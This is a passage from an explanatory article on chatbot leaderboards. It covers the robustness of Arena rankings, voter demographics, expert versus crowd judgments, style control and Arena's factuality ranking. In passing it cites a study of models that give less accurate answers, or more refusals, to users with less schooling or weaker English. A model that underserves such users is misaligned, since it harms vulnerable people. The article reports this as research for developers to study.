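| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, had the most robust ranking of the chatbot datasets. Huang and colleagues credit its carefully designed questions and its expert judges, who were mostly graduate students. However, it also compares only six models, so each model takes part in a large share of the battles, and changing its score takes a larger share of the votes. Rankings by AI judges were not consistently more or less sensitive than rankings by people.

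The share of votes that must be removed to erase one model's lead over another depends more on how close the two models are than on how certain their order is. If A wins 52% of its decisive votes against B, removing 4% of those votes, all of them wins for A, makes the two equal. The share is 4% whether there are 100 votes or a million, although a million would leave no doubt that A is ahead. In a dataset with dozens of models, most votes involve neither A nor B, so the removed votes are a much smaller share of the total.

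Other results in the paper point to a near-tie at the top of the Chatbot Arena data. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, a different model came first in 23 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the same model stayed first in all 100. After they removed all the second-place model's battles, they had to drop 38 votes to change the leader, instead of two. When they removed the battles of the second- through fifth-place models, they had to drop 63.

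Huang and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond near-ties, because it remained when they ranked models by confidence intervals. That method lets models with overlapping intervals share first place, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared it. However, this method also has a sharp boundary, since a small shift is enough to move a model into the top group if its interval ends just short of the leader's.

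Huang and colleagues showed that first place can depend on two unusual votes, but not that Arena's scores are generally unreliable. Developers should treat a one-point lead as a tie. They can use Huang and colleagues' method to choose which battles to read, since it finds a model's most surprising losses. When a model loses to a much weaker one, the voter may have made a mistake, or the model may have given an unusually bad answer.

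### When one score per model isn't enough

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds between two chatbots depend only on their own strengths, regardless of which other options are available. In a standard counterexample, half of commuters choose a car and half choose a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Under the assumption, the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, so each option should get a third of commuters. But the two buses would probably split the bus riders, and half the commuters would still drive.

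Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test this directly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* had four AI judges choose among three answers. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the other two lowered the copied answer's odds against the remaining answer by about 10%, as the bus example predicts. When the paper compared choices within each prompt, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

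Arena's votes can also test whether one score per model is enough. If it is, model A's results against other models should predict how often it beats model B. This prediction may fail for similar models. They share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare the few details that differ, and a model that is slightly better in those details may win more often than the scores predict.

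The paper tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. It labeled each pair of models by how closely they were related and gave each type of pair a multiplier, k:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (strength of A − strength of B)

Unrelated pairs have a k of 1. A k above 1 means that votes between related models are more one-sided than their scores predict. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%.

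| Pair | 2023–24, without ties | 2023–24, ties as half-wins | 2025, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from the same generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%. That is a lead of 105 rating points rather than 73. With that many votes, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

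The effect is smaller when ties count as half-wins, as Arena seems to count them, partly because related models tie more often. In the 2023–24 votes, 44% of battles between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The 2025 multipliers are less certain because they are based on far fewer votes.

Adjusting for related models barely changed the leaderboard. The average model moved by 2.2 points, the largest change was 8, and no two related models traded places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, where the standard formula works well. The adjustment predicted votes slightly better, mostly because it handled ties better. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* likewise found that modeling ties explicitly improved the fit to Arena's votes significantly.

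The error matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a new version, because the published scores may understate how often users would prefer it to the old one. Multiplying the score gap by 1.37 isn't a reliable fix. The paper applied multipliers from the 2023–24 votes to the 2025 votes but didn't establish that they improved predictions of which of two related models would win.

It is better to have the two versions compete directly. In the paper's simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. With votes against other opponents, an error of 2.5 points remained no matter how many votes were collected. A few hundred direct votes can therefore reveal a large improvement, but confirming that users prefer the new version 52% of the time would still take about 4,900.

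## How does the choice of voters change the ranking?

Even 4,900 direct votes between two versions of a chatbot show only which version those voters prefer. Studies that record who voted have found that preferences vary with age, profession and expertise. These differences usually move a model by a few places in the ranking, but they can matter a great deal for particular answers. A developer still has to work out whether a difference comes from voters' tastes, the questions they ask, or faults that only some of them notice.

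### What Arena's votes leave out

Arena's voters choose to take part, and outsiders know little about them. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called them "a large community of model enthusiasts". Scale AI, a data-labeling company, complained that popular leaderboards rely on hobbyists, though it was launching a competitor at the time. Arena's traffic has grown since then, so its voters may now be more typical. Researchers can't check this with the July 2025 votes, because LMArena lists no fields for age, job or country.

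Those votes also come with session IDs but no voter IDs. An older release, LMSYS (2023), included an anonymized user ID for each of 33,000 conversations.

Without voter IDs, developers can't tell whether votes are split because people disagree with each other or because each person votes inconsistently. This is why canceled votes could not show that language groups had conflicting tastes. If 60% of people always prefer model A and the rest always prefer model B, a developer could please nearly everyone by offering both kinds of answer. But if each person picks A 60% of the time, there are no separate groups to serve.

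Voter IDs help only if the same people vote repeatedly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* could group its older Arena votes by voter, but couldn't determine whether votes between related models were one-sided because voters differ or because of how each voter compares similar answers.

### Voters with known professions

Scale AI knows more about the voters on its own leaderboard, Showdown. It verifies their identities and allows each person one account. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quoted a product manager as saying that voters are unpaid but get free access to expensive models.

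Verified voters may not be typical. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 58.2% of users were aged 18 to 34 and only 7.4% were 55 or older. At least 88.6% had attended college. About 60% had taken part in three or fewer battles, too few to show whether a person's preferences are consistent.

*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used job titles from these users' résumés to test whether profession affects votes. The researchers added 209 profession-related parameters to a model of 108,176 battles and measured the improvement in fit with a likelihood-ratio statistic. If profession had no effect, the statistic would be about 209. It was 393, or 305 after they accounted for prompt topic, so topic explains about half of the excess over 209.

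The rest is probably real but small. The Akaike information criterion, a common safeguard against overfitting, requires an improvement of at least two per parameter, or 418 here. Separate scores for each profession would therefore probably predict new votes no better than shared scores.

A profession can still favor particular models. In 32,535 coding battles, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did. A coding ranking combines both groups' votes, so a company that sells tools to engineers should look at engineers' votes separately.

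Profession also affects what people ask. In a related set of 583,043 prompts, healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the health questions. They wrote 24% of the questions about treating severe psychiatric disorders, but less than 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. A health ranking would therefore mostly show which answers people outside healthcare prefer, on questions that professionals seldom ask.

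### How HUMAINE recruits and questions voters

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models. The researchers chose their voters instead of relying on volunteers, and paid 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare the models. All three researchers work at Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits if developers come to distrust open voting. Prolific has published the data, so others can check the results.

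The researchers recruited participants from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. One person could belong to several groups, such as Hispanic Americans, Democrats and Americans aged 18 to 34. They each chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. An AI monitor warned people who made little effort, and the researchers removed those who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

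Each participant then answered five questions by choosing one of the models or a tie. To develop the first four questions, the researchers had 514 people rate chatbots on 30 qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together so closely that the researchers combined the qualities into four groups. Asking ordinary users for more detailed ratings may therefore tell a developer little extra.

| Question | What participants compared | Ties |
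|---|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | How well the model did the task and understood it | 32–39%, depending on age |
| Communication style and presentation | Tone, personality and level of detail | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | How smoothly the model handled the conversation | – |
| Trust, ethics and safety | Reliability, transparency and conduct | 65% |
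| Overall winner | Everything together | 10% |

### From individual votes to a national ranking

HUMAINE's statistical model starts by giving each chatbot a global strength on each question. It then adds an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political group. A chatbot's adjustment for people over 55, for example, is positive if they like it more than other people do. For a particular voter, the advantage of A over B is:

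η = (strength of A − strength of B) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments) / √3

Each chatbot's total adjustment is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics, divided by √3 to keep the total on about the same scale as a single adjustment.

The advantage then determines the chance of each answer:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

A larger ν means more ties. The chance of a tie between two equally good models is ν / (2 + ν), which is 10% when ν is about 0.22 and 65% when ν is about 3.7.

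The model estimates all the adjustments together with partial pooling, which shrinks every age adjustment toward zero if age groups show no clear differences.

The last step is post-stratification, which weights each group's adjustment by the group's share of the population in census data. A chatbot's final score is its expected number of points from one match against each of the other 27, with half a point for a tie.

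The model assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, so it could miss a preference specific to older Black Conservatives, for example. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on tie rates and found that combinations of two traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation. Some combinations were rare, so the higher figures may partly reflect chance. Tie rates also don't show which models people preferred.

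### An example of reweighting

Post-stratification can reverse two models even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose model A wins 58% of battles against model B among people under 35, and 44% among older people. With Showdown's mix of ages, A wins

0.582 × 58% + 0.418 × 44% = 52.1%

and leads by about 15 rating points. But if people under 35 make up only 30% of the target population, A wins

0.30 × 58% + 0.70 × 44% = 48.2%

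and trails by about 13 points. The order changes when the share of younger people falls below 43%.

As with Arena's weighting of rarely matched pairs, this costs precision. In this example, 1,000 votes are worth only about 750 unweighted ones.

Reweighting also assumes that the voters in each group resemble the people in that group who didn't vote. A 60-year-old who tests chatbots on a research website may be more comfortable with computers than most 60-year-olds, and census weights can't correct for that.

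### What HUMAINE found

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, and led on all five questions. The paper is inconsistent about communication style, where it also describes a DeepSeek model as the leader.

Other models did much better on some questions than on others. Grok-3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on communication style and on fluidity, so its developer could reasonably start by improving its communication style and fluidity. Magistral Medium, from Mistral, ranked second on fluidity but seventh on task performance and 12th on trust.

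The trust ranking has the weakest support. Participants made about 24,000 comparisons, and 65% were ties on trust, which leaves about 8,400 decisive answers, or about 600 per model before they are split by group. Most people were looking up information, often about health, sports or cooking. Many of these conversations may never have tested a model's ethics or safety, so the ties don't show that the models are equally safe.

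Voters' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people also declared a tie for overall winner more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

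Chance can't easily explain why age mattered most. The groups had similar numbers of comparisons (1,848 to 2,636 each), so chance should have changed ranks about as much for ethnicity and politics. But age groups, like language groups, may have asked about different things.

Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which describes the first release with 27 models, concluded that differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. It also reported more disagreement by ethnicity than by politics. The later result was the reverse, so the small gap between the two gives developers little evidence about which divides voters more.

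### PRISM and differences between countries

An earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), covered many more countries. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants came from 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

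Each rating has an ID that links it to a detailed profile of the participant, so researchers can follow one person across conversations. People from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. In one set of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, seven came from religious people and seven from non-religious people. Even when the prompts were the same, individuals preferred different answers.

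Rankings also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, LLaMA-7B was seven places lower in Asia, Mistral-7B was seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 was four places lower in the United States. Some of these differences may be noise, because random samples of 100 people left the order of the top ten unclear.

In the representative US sample, even the most popular model had just a 45% chance of being someone's favorite when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues concluded that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. But an average model would be the favorite only 25% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry assumptions, a model that beats each of three equal rivals 71% of the time would also be the favorite 45% of the time, even if everyone had the same tastes.

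### Do experts and laypeople disagree?

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Jha focused on 2,885 pairs for which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs.

This figure alone doesn't prove that experts have different standards. If all four people had the same tastes but each departed from the usual choice 18% of the time, the two groups would still pick opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where both were unanimous. People could plausibly be that inconsistent, since the two experts disagreed on half of all the pairs.

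Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, but switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, enough to reorder models with similar win rates. Jha estimated that a similar switch would change at least one place in 86% of ten-model rankings and in nearly all 20-model ones. Longer rankings are more likely to change because their models' win rates are closer together.

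Ratings of summaries provide stronger evidence that crowdworkers and experts have different standards. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of four others, but the crowd's overall ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the experts'. If the crowdworkers had differed from the experts because they were careless, they wouldn't have agreed so well with one another.

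Experts can also notice faults that laypeople miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way.

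A developer of a counseling chatbot therefore needs counselors to review its replies. Votes on Arena's expert prompts can't replace those reviews, because the "expert" label describes the prompt rather than the voter. AI judges might not replace them either, since the three that Jha tested agreed with crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with experts.

### Rankings for several groups

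An average can hide what a large group prefers, even if the platform records every pairwise preference perfectly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with six models, a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, people have many different rankings, but everyone's favorite is a, b or c, and everyone puts f fourth.

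Every pair of models gets the same result in both populations. For example, model a beats f by 60% to 40% in each. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks f last in both. But the developer of f should respond differently in each case. In the first population, f is the favorite of 40% of people, and making it more like a could drive them away. In the second, f is nobody's favorite, so the same change carries much less risk.

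Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that protects large minorities through a rule called local stability. Under this rule, no more than 1/k of people may prefer any one model outside the top k to every model in it. In the first population, 40% prefer f to a, b and c. This is above the 33.3% limit for a top three, so f should be in the top three.

The researchers tested the standard ranking and their own method with simulated voters based on Arena data. When voters fell into tight clusters, the standard ranking violated the rule for the top four or five models, while their method satisfied it in every test. The simulation shows that a single ranking can fail people who use chatbots for different tasks. But the researchers built the clusters from prompt categories rather than individual voters, so the simulation doesn't show that Arena's actual voters form such groups.

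The mathematical guarantee is also loose. For a complete ranking, it allows roughly 64/k of people to prefer an outside model. For a top ten, that fraction is greater than 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The method also needs at least about k comparisons from each person, which the platform has to choose based on that person's earlier answers. Most Showdown users vote too rarely to provide that many.

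### Whose preferences should a developer follow?

Developers should weight voters to match the people the product is for. Census weights make sense for a chatbot that a government offers to all its citizens, but a company selling a coding assistant should give more weight to programmers. But weighting by current customers leaves out people who tried the product and gave up. A company that wants more older customers should examine older people's votes separately.

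A model can also suit people well on average while serving a minority poorly. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. In the US data, groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population better on average than the models representative groups of 100 chose, but left people who weren't white worse off. A developer can guard against this by setting a minimum acceptable result for each group as well as tracking the average.

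When groups disagree, the developer should first check whether one of them is getting worse answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether accuracy, truthfulness and refusals changed with a user's English proficiency, education and country of origin. If a model gives less accurate answers to people with less schooling, the developer should fix it, even if those people don't notice the errors.

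To find out whether the groups disagree because of faults in the answers or differences in taste, a developer can have experts check a set of answers for errors, then show the same answers to both groups. If the disagreement disappears, the groups were probably getting answers of different quality or asking about different things. If it remains, and the same people make the same choices later, personalization is more promising.

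Participants in PRISM's survey broadly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their values. Importance ratings for that averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Kirk and colleagues warn that some preferences work against people's own interests or those of others, so a developer shouldn't satisfy every stable preference.

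Personalizing by group may achieve little. In the earlier example, giving everyone model B would match 51.8% of preferences in the target population. Giving A to people under 35 and B to everyone else would raise this only to 56.6%. Letting people choose for themselves, or learning from each person's past choices, could do better if each person's preferences are consistent.

Existing votes may also fail to show that people want personalized answers, because people can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that answers from different models were too similar to reveal people's preferences on two major dimensions of global values. To learn about such preferences, a developer should deliberately write answers that differ, then ask the same people to compare them several times.

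## What are voters rewarding when they prefer an answer?

Chatbots' answers may be too similar to reveal people's values, but they clearly differ in length, layout and tone. Arena's voters tend to choose answers that are longer, more heavily formatted and more confident, as well as more accurate. Votes don't record reasons, so researchers measure features of both answers and look for the ones that winning answers share.

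### Style control

Style control adds such features to the Bradley-Terry regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it with four: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS computes a relative difference between the two answers:

difference = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescales the differences to make the features comparable and adds them to the formula for a win:

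P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here β is a model's strength, each z is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes. The regression estimates the β and γ values together. It can separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of length because answer lengths vary from battle to battle. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the regression attributes part of A's success to the length coefficient instead of A's strength.

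Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28, which is equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points. If model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, a lead of 70 points, and its answers usually have that length advantage, style control attributes 43 of the points to length. With the remaining 27-point lead, A would win about 54% of battles between answers of equal length.

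The table shows how the adjustment changed some models' ranks in August 2024. Models with overlapping confidence intervals shared a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length generally matters more to voters. How far a model moves depends on both the size of the coefficient and how unusual the model's style is.

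Scale AI found a similar pattern among users of its Showdown leaderboard. An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text where other models used Markdown, the markup that chat sites turn into headings and lists. When Scale AI controlled for formatting, o3 rose from ninth to fifth, but it fell back to ninth when Scale AI also controlled for length and loading time. A developer might win some of the votes lost because of plain text by instructing the model to use Markdown, which requires no retraining.

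In 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to sort each answer's tone into five levels from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After Arena adjusted for emojis and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

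### When style is part of quality

A long answer may win because the extra length is useful. A student who asks for help with an equation may want to see every step, which takes more words than giving only the result. Style control attributes the votes a model earns this way to length and gives the model less credit for them. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave a similar example, in which step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and better.

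Adjusting a ranking for loading time can also remove real differences in quality. Showdown's users preferred answers that took longer to arrive. Scale AI suggested that people may associate a wait with careful thought, but slow models often do think for longer, and their answers may be better for it. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh. Some of that drop may have come from removing credit for answers that thinking had improved.

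A single coefficient also can't suit every task. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. The coefficient for length was 0.334 across all prompts but only 0.156 for simple factual lookups. If Arena applied the overall coefficient to lookups, it would penalize long answers too much. In August 2025 Arena noted that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and made the unadjusted ranking the default for search.

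The adjusted score therefore doesn't measure a model's "real" quality, but a developer can use the gap between it and the unadjusted score as a warning. If a model drops ten places under style control, its rank depends heavily on presentation, or on something that tends to accompany it.

### How often do voters choose the correct answer?

Mathematics is a more direct test because many problems have one correct answer. Jung and colleagues started with 8,035 Arena prompts labeled as mathematics and had GPT-5.2 select the 2,773 with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each response was correct, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which the two AI judges agreed.

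| Correct answers | Share of battles | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 67% | Voters picked a winner 56% of the time |
| Exactly one | 23% | Voters chose the correct answer 74% of the time |
| Neither | about 10% | – |

Voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. The 26% of cases in which they didn't choose the correct answer may include ties, and perhaps some battles that both AI judges got wrong. But the 630 problems that Jung and colleagues dropped were probably harder than average, and voters may have done worse on those.

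Correctness couldn't settle most of the votes. About 800 votes picked a winner between two correct answers, while fewer than 500 battles had one correct and one incorrect answer. This makes a mathematics ranking surprisingly insensitive to accuracy. Suppose model A solves 95% of problems and model B 85%, and their errors are independent. Only A is right in 14.25% of battles, and only B in 4.25%. If voters choose the correct answer 74% of the time and otherwise split evenly, A wins

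14.25% × 0.74 + 4.25% × 0.26 + 81.5% × 0.5 = 52.4%

of its battles, a lead of 17 rating points. B makes three times as many mistakes as A, yet they cost it less than half of the 43 points that a typical difference in length was worth in LMSYS's data.

Jung and colleagues suspected that explanation style decided many votes between correct answers. They had GPT-5.2 tag each answer for six features, such as conciseness, elaboration and clear structure. When voters picked a winner, the two answers shared fewer features than randomly paired answers did. Of the winners, 50% were concise and 48% elaborated beyond the minimum, so voters weren't simply choosing the longer explanation. But these shares don't show which style voters prefer, because the losing answers may have had the same features just as often.

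A model that voters rank highly in mathematics can also be accurate. The model minimax-m1 came first in the votes and fourth in the share of correct answers.

### Arena's factuality ranking

Most questions outside mathematics have no single correct answer, but the answers often contain claims that someone can check. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with the results of such checks.

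Arena samples battles at random and breaks each answer into individual claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web, so it would keep a statement of the president's age but drop an opinion on the president's performance. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these probabilities against a set of claims with verified labels.

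| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Share of claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

Even at 87%, false claims would be common. If errors occurred independently, half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one.

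Each answer's truth score, t, is the average probability for its claims. The gap between the two scores gives the factuality result for A:

result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t(A) − t(B)) / T))

The result is 0.5 for equal scores and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. Arena sets the constant T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Answers that make no checkable claims need their own rule:

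- If only one answer makes claims and they are truthful overall, the battle is a tie.
- If only one answer makes claims and they are false overall, that answer loses.
- If neither makes claims, the battle counts only toward preference.

An answer that makes no claims can never lose on factuality, but it can't beat a truthful answer either. Arena relies on human votes to penalize models that avoid making claims.

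To combine the two signals, Arena fits one rating per model by minimizing

(1 − w) × preference loss + w × factuality loss

plus a small penalty that keeps ratings from becoming extreme. Both losses have the usual Bradley-Terry form, one computed from votes and the other from factuality results. The weight w is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking depends only on votes, and at 100% only on factuality.

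### What the factuality weight decides

With just two models, and each loss averaged over its own battles, the combined win rate is a weighted average. Suppose A wins 56% of the votes but scores 42% on factuality. At the default weight, A's combined win rate is

0.75 × 56% + 0.25 × 42% = 52.5%

and A stays ahead. B takes the lead once the weight exceeds 43%. If A scored only 30% on factuality, its combined win rate would be 49.5%, and B would already lead at 25%.

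Data can't show how much weight a ranking should give to factuality. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* says that 25% is enough to keep unfactual models away from the top while respecting human preference. It advises against 100% because the checking is pedantic. At that weight, an answer with one true claim would beat a much more helpful answer whose many claims are 90% true. The averaging also treats every claim alike, so a wrong date in an aside lowers the score as much as a wrong dose of medicine. A company that builds a medical assistant would want a higher weight than one that builds a story-writing assistant, but users of the site can't change the weight, and factuality is off by default.

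Preference and factuality were only weakly correlated. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight increased. Models at the top of one ranking will usually be closer to average on any second measure only weakly related to the first, so this drop alone doesn't show that pleasing voters makes a model less truthful.

As the weight increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Only OpenAI's flagship models had become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, even though it had released newer ones.

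Voters in general liked Grok 4.1 better than Grok 4, but the Grok 4.1 models were much less factual, and on expert prompts Grok 4.1 had made almost no progress over Grok 4. Its developer would have good reason to check what had changed in training, since these are two independent signs of the same problem. The developer could start with legal and government questions, where models in general made the most false claims, rather than mathematics, where they did well.

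Style control and the factuality ranking both address the worry that an attractive presentation may hide errors. Style control adjusts for the presentation, while the factuality ranking is based on finding the errors, which has the advantage of giving developers specific false claims to investigate.

### Describing preferences in words

Researchers chose in advance to measure length, tone and factuality, so those measurements can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to look for. Several methods instead use AI to propose reasons for votes and then test those reasons.

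*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two models at a time. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes traits on which the models differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two AI judges then decide which answer in each new pair shows more of the trait. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as no difference. *VibeCheck* drops traits on which the judges rarely agree or which barely distinguish the models, and uses the rest to predict which model wrote each answer and which answer the voter chose. GPT-4o then looks for missed traits in the pairs whose authorship was predicted wrongly.

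Dunlap and colleagues studied Arena battles between Llama 3 70B and two stronger models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to find out why voters liked Llama so much. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics, and these traits were all associated with winning. A classifier using the traits could identify which model wrote an answer with 80% accuracy, but could predict the vote with only 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A generic list of ten traits predicted votes about as well. Individual votes therefore depended mostly on other factors or chance.

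The effects also depended on the task. Answers with humor and emotional language tended to win in writing and lose in science and coding, where rigorous reasoning mattered most. Making a model funnier on every task might therefore gain votes in writing but lose them in coding.

To validate VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues compared its findings with differences that 200 people had noticed between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. It found most of them but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. This is a serious gap for developers and a reason to check answers for factual accuracy separately.

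Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct the votes. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers and the vote, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The researchers group similar principles by converting them into vectors and clustering them.
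3. They keep one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often it gives the same choice as the voter.
5. They discard principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keep the best few.

Language models can often predict which answer people will prefer without being given any principles, so reconstructing ordinary votes is weak evidence that the principles explain them. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed the votes in one dataset. GPT-4o's choices matched only 27% of the reversed votes by default, but 66% after it received principles derived from 65 other pairs, so the principles had captured something about the votes that its default choices did not reflect.

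The researchers also used the method to suggest why one regional group in the PRISM study ranked Mistral-7B unusually high. The principles for that group favored concise answers. But this explanation came from only 30 pairs, and they tested it on the same pairs, so it is at best a hypothesis to test with new votes.

A later toolkit tests a fixed list of traits on any set of votes. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have an AI judge mark which answer shows more of each trait, and then compute the trait's strength:

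strength = agreement beyond chance × share of battles in which the trait differs

Suppose one answer has clearly more formatting than the other in 60% of battles, and voters choose the more formatted answer in 64% of those. Agreement beyond chance is 0 if voters choose that answer 50% of the time and 1 if they choose it 100% of the time, so here it is 0.28. The strength is 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.17. The table shows results for 10,000 English conversations from Arena in summer 2024.

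| Answers that voters favored | Strength | Answers that voters disfavored | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

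Formatting has a higher strength than factual correctness here, partly because two answers differ in layout more often than in accuracy. The ranking therefore doesn't mean that voters would choose a neat false answer over a plain true one. Refusals have a low strength because they are rare, but voters penalize them heavily when they occur.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer in a pair into a vector and subtract one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is prominent and names the feature, and a separate AI judge checks the name on 300 new pairs. A regression then estimates each feature's effect on votes, controlling for answer length.

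On Arena, Markdown formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. Movva and colleagues left out math, coding and other questions with objective answers, so these effects apply to conversations that are more subjective.

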